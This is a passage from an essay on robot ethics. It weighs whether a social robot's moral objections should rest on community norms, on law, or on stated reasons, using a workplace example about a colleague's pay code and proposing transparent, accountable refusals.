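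Designers can also impose norms without meaning to. Williams, Matuszek and colleagues argue that a robot's default identity is likely to reflect the assumptions and tastes of white, male-dominated and heterosexual culture unless designers pay attention to it. They say a robot with a neutral gender or race may not be realistic, because people apply gendered and racial norms to any way of speaking. In 2023 they also advised against using large language models to generate robots' speech, partly because it could make accidental moral influence more likely. The models have improved a great deal since then, but it is still hard to predict what a model will output about right and wrong.

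### Community, law or reasons

Designers have three obvious ways to limit this power. They could use the norms of the community the robot serves, use the law, or have the robot state reasons and leave the judgement to the hearer.

| Source of the robot's objections | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Norms the community agrees on | The people who live with the robot decide | A majority, or whoever runs the meeting, can silence the rest |
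| Norms set by law | The rules are public, and an employer cannot rewrite them | The law ignores much of everyday morality and can be unjust |
| Reasons, with the judgement left to the hearer | Hearers can disagree | Somebody still chooses the reasons and decides what the robot will refuse |

Williams, Matuszek and colleagues favour involving communities, because communities weigh the risks and benefits of robots differently. They recommend designing robots with attention to the needs and vulnerabilities of the people concerned. It can be difficult to decide who belongs to the community. On a hospital ward, the managers, nurses, cleaners and patients may have different ideas about when it is acceptable to wake someone. In an open meeting, people may also say only what they think they are supposed to say. A secret ballot would be better, since the women in Bicchieri's example might vote against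 the veil if nobody could see how they voted. The community would also have to vote again from time to time. Otherwise a robot would go on enforcing the old agreement after people had changed their minds, which would make the change harder for them to notice.

The law protects Sam against only the most serious of Riley's requests. Taking a colleague's pay code is probably illegal in most places, so a robot that followed the law would refuse to hand it over, whatever the team thought. But it is legal to agree that Sam is unqualified or to pretend not to recognise him. A robot that followed the team's norms might object to both, but it might join in if everyone on the team disliked Sam. The law would also give no protection against a government that had made it illegal to criticise officials.

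Stating reasons comes closest to what chatbot developers now tell their models to do. It treats people as capable of judging for themselves, and a mistaken reason is easier to challenge than a bare verdict. Someone who hears "Sam could lose his pay" can reply that Sam asked her to fetch the code. But true reasons can still be one-sided. The company's robot could truthfully tell workers that leaving early means more work for their colleagues, without mentioning that the company has cut staff. A robot also has to do something while the hearer thinks. Sam still loses his money if the robot hands over the code and only adds a remark about his pay.

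A designer could combine the three options, because they answer somewhat different questions. The designer could base the robot's refusals on the law and on protecting people who might get hurt. The community could decide by secret ballot which other matters, if any, it wants the robot to mention. In either case, the robot would briefly give its reason, without blame, and say who is answerable for the rule. An employer could add rules about the work, but the robot would have to present them as the company's rules, not as morality. If the robot says "The company asks you to stay until six," a worker is still free to think that the company is asking too much.
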